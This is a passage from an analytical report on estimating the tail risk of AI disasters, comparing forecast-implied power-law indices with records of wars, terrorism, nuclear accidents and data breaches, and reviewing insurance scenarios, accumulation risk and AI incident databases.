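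We could not judge whose estimates of rare disasters to trust from their record on ordinary questions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. A forecaster could therefore overstate the risk of rare disasters by a factor of a thousand for an entire career without anyone noticing.

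Freitas-Groff offers the best reply. People who disagree can keep proposing rival reference classes, which he calls "reference-class tennis", but some classes are more plausible than others, and comparing them shows what a person must believe to reach a high or low estimate. For example, Dickens's 6% requires AI disasters to differ greatly from wars, and Grilo's one in a million requires confidence that they don't. Their exchange over the borrowed tail index made this disagreement clear but did not settle who was right.

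A reader of AI as Normal Technology also objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI would increase it. The two recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor at a more basic level. It predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that its present limits no longer matter. If so, the record of earlier disasters would be even less relevant. This is an argument for worrying more about AI, but like Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, it doesn't support a borrowed index.

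### The indices that forecasts imply

Nobody needs to choose a reference class to work out the index that a set of forecasts implies. If forecasters give probability p to an event of some size, the expected number of such events is −ln(1 − p), assuming that they arrive independently. Write λ₁ for the expected number of events with at least x₁ deaths, and λ₂ for those with at least x₂. A power law through both points has

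α = ln(λ₁/λ₂)/ln(x₂/x₁)

In the persuasion tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median forecast among AI experts was a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of AI-caused extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%. The table gives the implied tail index for these forecasts and several others, using Metaculus and Manifold values from about early 2025.

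| Forecast | Smaller event | Larger event | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts, by 2100 | a tenth of humanity, 12% | extinction, 3% | 0.62 |
| Tournament superforecasters, by 2100 | a tenth, 2.13% | extinction, 0.38% | 0.75 |
| Tournament superforecasters, by 2030 | a tenth, 0.01% | extinction, 0.0001% | 2.0 |
| Metaculus, this century | a tenth | 95% of humanity, half as likely | 0.31 |
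| Manifold, before 2029 or 2030 | 1,000 deaths, 55% | extinction, 5–13% | 0.11–0.17 |
| 2026 survey experts, by 2050 | 50 deaths or $100 billion, 62% | a tenth, 1–5% | 0.18–0.28 |

The tournament experts' index matches the pandemic index to two decimal places. But the superforecasters' index falls from 2.0 to 0.75 when the deadline moves from 2030 to 2100. A later deadline by itself should raise both probabilities by about the same factor and leave the index unchanged. The forecasters evidently expected AI disasters to become more dangerous as well as more frequent, so one index can't describe both periods.

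The forecasts also imply a smaller index when they start from smaller disasters. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70% chance by 2050, higher than experts did, while the general public gave it 35%. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, the median expert gave 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Combining these newer figures with the tournament's 3% for extinction would be a mistake, because with slow progress, extinction (3%) would appear more likely than a catastrophe that includes it (2%).

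Metaculus separates the frequency of AI catastrophes from their severity more clearly. It gave a 33% chance that some disaster would reduce the world's population by a tenth this century. Its forecast that AI would be the cause, from a question by Tamay in the *Ragnarök Question Series*, has been 35% and 40% at different times. These numbers determine how likely an AI catastrophe is, but the tail index of 0.31 depends only on a separate forecast that half of such catastrophes would kill at least 95% of humanity.

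Even large surveys are less useful when they use severity ratings. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk and judged that 18 had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*. But in *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, an outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or intangible harm to civilisation. The answers therefore can't be converted into α, and neither can the severity ratings of AI incidents.

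### Why a match with 0.62 is weak evidence

The experts' 0.62 gives little independent support for using the pandemic index, because any two probabilities produce an index, whether or not a power law is correct, and values near 0.62 are easy to get. Anyone who thinks that 10% to 50% of AI catastrophes of this size would kill everyone implies an α between 0.3 and 1. Most people who take extinction seriously but don't think it inevitable would probably choose a percentage in that range without knowing anything about past pandemics.

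The tournament's superforecasters did not apply the historical pandemic pattern even to pandemics. They gave a 1.8% chance that a pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 and only about a 0.01% chance that one would cause extinction, which implies an α of about 2. With the historical α of 0.62, their chance of extinction would have been about forty times as high. They probably didn't apply the pattern to AI either.

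Medians also don't show how much individual forecasters disagree. On the Metaculus question about catastrophes that kill 95% of humanity, the middle half of forecasts ranged from 15% to 87.5%, which corresponds to an α from 0.84 down to 0.06. Grilo (2024) found in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* that 7 of 163 tournament forecasters gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero. The implied index is infinite for any of them who thought a smaller AI catastrophe was possible. The tournament's background material may also have influenced the answers, since it listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%.

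The same two probabilities could come from a process that doesn't follow a power law. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts generally worry about people using AI as a weapon and about losing control of it. Suppose that misuse has about a 9% chance of killing between a tenth and a third of humanity, and that a loss of control has a 3% chance of killing everyone. Together, these reproduce the tournament experts' 12% and 3% almost exactly. The two explanations differ only for death tolls between a tenth of humanity and everyone. A power law gives about a 4.6% chance that at least half of humanity dies, compared with 3% under the two-part explanation, but the tournament figures for a tenth of humanity and for extinction can't show which explanation is right.

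Extending the experts' line to smaller disasters is a stronger test. If α is 0.62 for disasters of every size, their 12% chance of a catastrophe implies about 3,700 AI disasters with at least 50 deaths by 2100, or nearly 50 a year. The AI record so far contains a few disputed cases, and the experts' forecast in the 2026 survey implies at most about one such disaster by 2050.

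## What could be used in place of the pandemic record?

No other disaster record provides a tail index (α) that can be applied directly to AI. Nuclear accidents and data breaches have more in common with AI failures than pandemics do, but their indices were calculated from financial losses and stolen records, not deaths. Some researchers and insurers instead estimate how often each kind of disaster might happen and how much harm it would do, then combine these estimates to get the tail. This makes the assumptions easier to question, but the estimated chance of the largest death tolls still depends mostly on judgement.

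### Wars, terrorism, nuclear accidents and data breaches

Wars involve planning and opponents who adapt, so they resemble a conflict with an AI system more than a plague does. Cirillo and Taleb's earlier paper, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016), covers 565 conflicts over two thousand years and estimates α at between 0.4 and 0.7. Clauset's *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) covers 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and its estimate for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths corresponds to an α of 0.53. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller found no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate.

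Clauset reports a density exponent of 1.53, which is α plus 1, so his α is 0.53. The index of 1.60 that Grilo took from wars also looks like a density exponent. If it is, the corresponding α is 0.60, and his impossible figure of 239% becomes 24%.

Terrorism is the closest match for human misuse of AI, because small groups try to kill people and governments try to stop them. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) used 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. Their fit starts at about ten deaths and gives an α of about 1.4. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly six times as many people as the next deadliest event. Clauset and Woodard estimated that a record like this one had an 11–35% chance of containing an attack at least that large. The range is wide partly because, even with thousands of events, different tail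 curves fit the data about equally well.

In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007), Clauset, Young and Gleditsch suggest that the death tolls of attacks might follow a power law because an attack's potential toll grows exponentially with planning time, while the chance that the plot survives falls exponentially. In this model, the tail index depends on the ratio of the two rates, just as α = d/h does for an epidemic that authorities are trying to control. If AI let attackers plan faster without helping the police equally, the tail would become heavier, and the index from past attacks would be out of date.

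Nuclear power, like AI, involves complex technology and shared designs. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, analysed the cost of 175 nuclear incidents and accidents. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the median cost fell to less than a third of its earlier level, but the distribution of costs developed a very heavy tail, with an α of 0.5 to 0.6. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. The industry apparently became better at preventing or containing ordinary accidents but did not eliminate the worst ones.

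Wheatley and colleagues found that the most extreme events were larger than even a heavy-tailed power law fitted to the rest would predict. They call these outliers "dragon kings" and attribute them to a runaway process that begins once an accident gets past a certain point. This is a real example of the problem that we can learn little from small events about a separate group of very large ones.

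Data breaches could be used instead, because they involve software, attackers and flaws that many organisations share. *The extreme risk of personal data breaches and the erosion of privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2016) fitted a power law with an upper limit to breaches of more than 50,000 records. The index fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, which means that very large breaches came to make up a larger share, so an analyst who kept using the 2007 figure would soon have understated the risk. *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) instead found that a log-normal distribution described breach sizes well, so the two papers disagree about which distribution fits, as researchers do about epidemics.

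| Record | Quantity | Sample | α | What it shares with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed conflicts (Cirillo and Taleb) | Deaths | 565 conflicts | 0.4–0.7 | Intent, opponents who adapt |
| Wars between states (Clauset) | Battle deaths | 95 wars | 0.53 | Intent, opponents who adapt |
| Terrorist attacks (Clauset and Woodard) | Deaths | 13,274 attacks | 1.4 | Misuse by small groups |
| Nuclear accidents (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette) | Cost | 175 events | 0.5–0.6 | Complex technology, common designs |
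| Data breaches (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette) | Records exposed | Breaches above 50,000 records, 2000–2015 | 0.57, falling to 0.37 | Software, attackers, common flaws |

### Why a similar index is not enough

Apart from terrorism, every index in the table is at most 0.7, and the pandemic estimate of 0.62 falls in the same range. This agreement strengthens the case for a heavy tail, but it is weaker evidence that large disasters of any kind have an α of about 0.6, because the records measure different things.

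We can learn little about deaths from an index (α) for cost or stolen records. If deaths grow in proportion to cost^k, the index for deaths is the index for cost divided by k. For example, if α is 0.55 for cost and k is 0.5, the index for deaths is 1.1. This conversion would fail for nuclear accidents, because their costs and deaths are only loosely related. Fukushima is the second most expensive accident in the data, but its radiation killed very few people, if any.

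The records differ enough to change the answers to most practical questions. An event a thousand times as large is 13 times less likely under the latest index for data breaches, 0.37, and about 16,000 times less likely under the index for terrorism. The two indices also lie on opposite sides of 1, the point at which the effect of correlation between AI systems can reverse.

Terrorism is the only record of deaths in the table whose fit covers events near the legal floor of 50 deaths. Its index implies that about one in 630 events with at least 50 deaths would reach 5,000, while the pandemic index would imply one in 17. A regulator concerned with ordinary misuse has good reason to prefer the terrorism figure. The choice is much less clear for an AI-assisted epidemic, because nearly all the attacks in the terrorism record used guns or explosives, which can't spread from person to person.

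Common causes are hard to find in these records because analysts often count the victims of one fault separately. In 2023, criminals used a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations. A list with one entry per organisation would show thousands of breaches, although they all had the same source. An index fitted to such a list has the same problem as one fitted to AI failures counted hospital by hospital.

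### Lookalike distributions

A different approach is to borrow a distribution for one component of a system, then add the ways AI might change it. Perrier calls the result a lookalike distribution and demonstrates it on a delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them.

The first step is to find a comparable process that people have already measured. For the warehouse, this could be the time conventional machines take to pick an order. Perrier models manual or semi-automated picking times with a gamma distribution, a common choice for waiting times, and sets the average at 10 units of time. Perrier then assumes that an AI-driven robot would need only 8 units on average.

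Next, the analyst mixes in a small probability, ε, of extreme failure:

F(t) = (1 − ε) × F_ordinary(t) + ε × F_extreme(t)

In the example, ε is 2%, and the extreme picking times follow a power law. Perrier builds the other stages the same way, with different distributions for each.

The third step is to describe how the stages depend on one another. A bad forecast might slow the warehouse, for instance. A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into one while leaving each of them unchanged. With three stages, the joint distribution is

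F(x₁, x₂, x₃) = C(F₁(x₁), F₂(x₂), F₃(x₃))

where C is the copula. It determines how likely the stages are to go badly at the same time.

A computer then simulates the whole business many times. These are the results for the total time or cost.

| | No AI | AI in the warehouse only | AI at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.0 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| Chance of exceeding 30 | 17% | 11% | 5% |
| Average of the worst 5% of outcomes | 50 | 45 | 63 |

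With AI at every stage, bad outcomes are less than a third as common, but the worst ones are worse. A manager who looked only at how often the total exceeded 30 would miss the increase in severity. Perrier chose the inputs to illustrate the method, so the result is not evidence about real AI systems.

To estimate deaths from AI dosing errors in hospitals, an analyst might start with the record of dosing errors in hospitals without AI, then add a small chance of a much deadlier failure. The estimate for ordinary errors would be based on data, but the analyst would still have to judge how likely an extreme failure is, how severe it could be, and how strongly failures at different hospitals are linked.

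Severity is the most important of these for very large tolls. Doubling ε only doubles the probability of each very large toll. But changing the index of the extreme part from 1.4, as in terrorism, to 0.55, as in nuclear accidents, makes a toll 10,000 times the starting point about 2,500 times as likely. The method therefore still has the problem of borrowing an index, but only for the part of the distribution where data are missing.

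The choice of copula can matter almost as much. Perrier's simulation uses a Gaussian copula, which links the stages as if they followed a joint bell curve, so the link between failures weakens as they become rarer. If two hospitals each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure and the copula's correlation is 0.5, then when one fails, the other has about a 5% chance of failing too. If each failure has a 1 in a million chance, this falls to about 0.4%. A faulty update doesn't fit this pattern because it makes both hospitals fail, however rare it is. Perrier also lists the t-copula, which keeps extreme failures linked. With the same correlation and four degrees of freedom (a setting that controls the strength of this link), the second hospital's chance of failing would stay at about 25% or higher.

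Judgements of this kind are easy to get wrong without noticing. In Perrier's forecasting stage, ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10, while the supposedly extreme errors average about 3.7. The extreme errors are therefore often smaller than the ordinary ones and add almost nothing to the tail.

The last step is to update the distribution as the AI system produces data. Perrier describes two ways to do this. The analyst can revise ε and the shape of the tail directly, or can start by assuming that AI performs like the process it replaced, then refit the curve to the new data and test whether it still fits. Both will improve the estimate for ordinary failures fairly quickly, but the tail takes much longer. An analyst needs about 25 extreme failures to estimate α with even a 20% standard error. If one use in 100,000 ends in such a failure, collecting 25 takes around 2.5 million uses,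 and far more if the failures share causes.

### Written scenarios and expert estimates

Lookalike distributions work only for failures that somebody has thought of. The US Treasury deals with a similar problem in terrorism insurance by writing hypothetical scenarios. In one exercise, it described an attack of a kind that had never happened, in which a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and asked insurers to estimate what they would have to pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

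*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this routinely for AI. One group writes a detailed scenario, such as a terrorist who uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 people on the New York subway. A separate group of underwriters (the people who decide which risks an insurer will accept and at what price) estimates how often such an event would happen and how much loss it would cause. An agency combines these estimates with data on real events, publishes the result and commissions the next scenario.

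The underlying mathematics is the compound Poisson process, which insurers have long used. Events arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year, and each causes a random loss Z. If N(t) events have happened by time t, the total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

The average loss per year is the average number of events per year, λ, multiplied by the average loss per event. If there are several types of disaster, the analyst calculates this for each type and adds the results. Unlike a borrowed tail index, this calculation accounts for how often disasters happen.

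Three invented scenarios show how a tail emerges from such a list.

| Scenario | One event every | Deaths | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty dosing advice in many hospitals | 10 years | 200 | 20 |
| An AI error that cuts power in winter | 50 years | 3,000 | 60 |
| An AI-assisted epidemic | 200 years | 2 million | 10,000 |

In this list, events with at least 200 deaths happen 0.125 times a year, those with at least 3,000 deaths 0.025 times, and those with 2 million deaths 0.005 times. The implied index α is 0.59 between the first two tolls and 0.25 between the second and third. Nobody had to choose α to make the list, and no single α describes all of it. But the 2-million-death epidemic accounts for 99% of the average deaths per year, so the average depends almost entirely on guesses about how often that epidemic happens and how many people it kills. If it happened once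 in 2,000 years instead of once in 200, the average would fall from about 10,000 deaths a year to about 1,100.

Carpenter and colleagues argue that analysts who rely only on history will underestimate the risk, because they leave out disasters that people can imagine but have not yet seen. In their model, such an analyst notices only a fraction π of the imagined risk and so misses a fraction 1 − π of its expected loss. They also think that having writers produce the stories and underwriters separately judge their probability would restrain panic, because an underwriter can give even a terrifying story a very low probability.

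That restraint depends on underwriters judging rare events well. Carpenter and colleagues consider a case in which underwriters' errors shrink as the imagined disaster gets larger. The errors seem at least as likely to grow, since larger disasters are normally rarer and forecasts of them are harder to check. The model also treats errors in the estimated losses as averaging out to zero, but underwriters who read the same reports could easily all be wrong in the same direction.

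Detailed scenarios are also hard to assign useful probabilities to. A car bomb at a named corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday has almost no chance of happening. Analysts need the probability of all the attacks that the scenario represents, and they have to decide how broad that group is. If ten scenarios describe slightly different attacks on a subway, adding their rates may count the same risk several times.

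The mathematics also excludes the tails that cause most concern. Carpenter and colleagues assume that each type of disaster has a finite average loss, which rules out any power law with an α of 1 or less. Their formulas for the margin of error also use the variance, which is infinite unless α is above 2, and every α in the table of disaster records is below 2. A cap on deaths would make the average and variance finite, but both would then depend heavily on the cap, as they did for pandemics.

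This is less of a problem if each scenario has a definite toll, because the tail then comes from the list of scenarios rather than from a curve. But the list must be reasonably complete. Carpenter and colleagues accept that some disasters will remain unimagined, and warn that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident about what is left.

### How well have insurers judged rare disasters?

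Insurers have priced disasters with few precedents for decades, so their record gives some idea of how far to trust such judgements. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that insurers handle recognised risks fairly well but unrecognised ones very badly.

Nuclear power is the best example of insurance premiums predicting risk successfully. A 1981 study inferred from American insurers' premiums that they expected about one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation. A government report at the time estimated one per 20,000 years. In 1992, researchers compared both figures with the accident record and found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

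Insurers failed most clearly with terrorism before 2001. They usually covered it in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, and the September 11 attacks took them by surprise. Their record on COVID-19 was mixed. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well, but companies that insured businesses against interruption had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily, in some cases because courts rejected their view that the policies excluded pandemics.

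This record supports the first half of the proposal by Carpenter and colleagues. If the main failure is not thinking of a risk at all, writing scenarios addresses it directly. The record provides much less evidence about whether underwriters can estimate the far tail. The nuclear insurers succeeded in estimating how often serious accidents happen, but they didn't need to know how bad the worst accident could be because their payouts were limited.

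Much of the apparent disagreement between estimates of cyberattack losses comes from differing definitions. Trout lists forecasts of catastrophic cyber losses ranging from about $24 billion to $1.1 trillion. The smaller figure is for insured losses in the United States, and the larger is for harm to the American economy over five years. Two estimates of insured losses in the United States, from 2019 and 2023, are much closer, at $23.8 billion and $30 billion. Even these are only partly comparable, since the first is based on selected scenarios and the second is a loss expected once in 250 years.

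Cyber disasters have so far stayed within what insurers could absorb. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost them about $3 billion, but American cyber insurers' losses and legal costs that year came to only 32% of premiums. Exclusions and limits for catastrophes helped keep that figure low, so it doesn't prove that anyone had estimated the risk of extreme losses correctly.

### Why insurers exclude shared losses

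Accumulation risk is insurers' term for the danger that one cause will produce claims under many policies at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author is also Trout, describes several ways it could arise with AI. A fault at one of the few dominant model providers could affect thousands of businesses, as could an outage at Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which supply about 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on. A court ruling could make many companies liable at once, even without a technical fault. AI agents could also react to one another in a loop, as trading programs have done in sudden market crashes.

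The paper proposes setting a premium by multiplying estimates of severity, probability and amount of use, adjusting for the system and the industry, and then adding a charge for accumulation. Tests can help estimate some of these inputs. Running an agent on realistic tasks shows roughly how often it fails, and deliberately attacking it shows roughly how bad the failures can be. The charge for accumulation, which the paper identifies as the most uncertain part of the price, remains a judgement because no comparable test exists for it.

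To estimate losses from AI-caused disasters, insurers would need catastrophe models like those they use for hurricanes. The modeller defines an event, works out which customers it would reach and what each would lose, and repeats this for many events. This produces a curve that shows the loss expected once in 100 or 250 years. For AI, the modeller would need to know which businesses depend on the same models, cloud services and tools, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that nobody is tracking this systematically.

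Such a map would be more useful than another borrowed index because it would replace some of the judgement with measurement. It would show how many sites a fault in a particular model could reach. When the deaths at each site are limited, that number largely determines the tail of the distribution of death tolls. Researchers would still need to estimate how often faults occur and how deadly they are.

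Insurers currently avoid the problem by refusing to cover much of it. Many AI policies have limits in the tens of millions of dollars, and some exclude losses that begin with a failure at the company that supplies the model. Insurers restrict coverage because one fault could lead many customers to make claims at once. If an insurer sells 1,000 policies with a limit of $10 million each, independent failures might cost it a few tens of millions of dollars in a bad year, but a fault shared by every customer could cost it $10 billion. Selling more policies doesn't remove this risk, as the formula from Xu and colleagues shows. Higher premiums would also give customers little reason to be more careful, because no single customer can do much to prevent a fault in the supplier's model.

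*Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that private insurers will offer some cover for AI catastrophes that cost up to about $50 billion, but almost none beyond that. It rates the risk of accumulation, where one cause produces many insured losses, as low or manageable at present. This is because many developers keep a second provider as a backup, and companies replace models so often that old flaws may not last long. A second provider helps when a service goes down, but much less when the first model keeps running and gives dangerous advice.

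Exclusions and payout limits also affect what we can learn from insurance claims. If insurers don't cover shared failures, those failures won't appear in the claims. If a policy pays at most $50 million, a $5 billion loss may appear as $50 million. An index fitted to such data would probably make the tail look too thin, because the largest losses would be missing or understated.

There are also few insurance claims to study yet. Xu and colleagues found no completed claim histories for AI agents, so they tested their pricing method mainly on simulated customers. The method applies written rules to a log of an agent's actions to estimate the likely claim. In the simulation, it cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. But the simulated losses also came from written rules, so the result shows only that the prices matched those rules, and real losses could differ. Their formula also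 caps the insurance payout, which makes the method suitable for setting premiums but not for studying disasters.

### Are AI incidents becoming rarer or more severe?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes the most direct attempt to measure a trend. It combines reports in the AI Incident Database, disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and lawsuits into one index of incidents. A second index measures use by the number of users and messages, the amount of text processed, and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year, while use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% in two years.

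The fall in the ratio doesn't depend on any single source of data. The ratio still fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two sources. But the comparison covers only three years, and the incident index mixes very different things. The company disclosures include banned accounts and removed content, so they count some harm that the companies prevented. Hardly any of the incidents involve a death, so the ratio could fall while deaths per use rose.

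A lower rate per use also doesn't mean fewer incidents. There were almost four times as many incidents in 2025 as in 2023, because use grew much faster than reliability. The total matters more than the rate per use for λ, the yearly frequency of AI disasters.

The evidence on severity is more limited. The paper cites a 2025 lawsuit in which a solar company blames false statements in Google's AI search results for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. It places this case between the 2022 airline refund dispute and the recent wrongful-death suits, some of which it expects to settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each. It concludes that the tail of the severity distribution may be getting thicker.

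This doesn't follow from record losses alone, because the largest event in a sample normally grows with the number of events. If α stayed at 0.62 and the yearly number of incidents rose almost fourfold, the largest incident of the year would typically be about eight times as severe. To show that the tail itself had changed, analysts would have to compare the proportion of large incidents in different years, using a consistent measure of severity. The paper's other argument is stronger. AI systems now have access to money, databases and critical software that earlier chatbots lacked, so one failure can do more damage, though how much more is still a matter of judgement. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks and stands to gain if businesses take them seriously, although the paper discloses the weaknesses in its data.

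### What AI incident databases record about deaths

Most fatal incidents in the AI Incident Database involve only a few deaths. Typical cases include crashes of self-driving or partly automated cars and suicides that followed long conversations with a chatbot. A curve fitted to these incidents would mainly describe how many people can die in a car crash. Freitas-Groff tried fitting one and got an α between 0.49 and 0.84, depending on whom he counted as a victim.

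The count of AI disasters depends on how we define them, as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes show. A faulty automatic control system contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 189 and 157 people. Grouping deaths by source gives one event with 346 deaths, while counting each crash separately gives two smaller ones. People who don't regard the system as AI would exclude both crashes. Because there are so few events of this size, a decision about one case can change the whole tail of the distribution.

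The database also relies heavily on media reports, which biases it toward large disasters. Journalists are far more likely to cover a disaster with hundreds of deaths than a single death in a hospital. The estimate of α could therefore be too low, as it may be for historical epidemics. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that underreporting may also be growing as AI failures become routine. Some failures go unnoticed because the system appears to work normally while giving plausible but wrong answers.

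Better reporting would not produce an index soon. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey expected only about one large AI disaster by 2050. At that rate, collecting the 25 events needed for a standard error of 20% would take about 600 years. Even a five-year record would combine very different systems, because AI is changing quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months.

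Databases can still help with the methods that build a tail from parts. The paper's proposed template for incident reports includes the underlying model, the product version and the root cause. Investigators could use these to connect failures in different places to one fault, even when nobody died. The template also includes the type of harm and the estimated loss, but its preliminary list has no separate entry for the number of deaths, which any later estimate of α would need. Reports of near misses would be especially valuable because near misses are more common than disasters. According to the paper, developers are unlikely to volunteer reports that could damage their reputations, and governments will probably have to require some disclosure.
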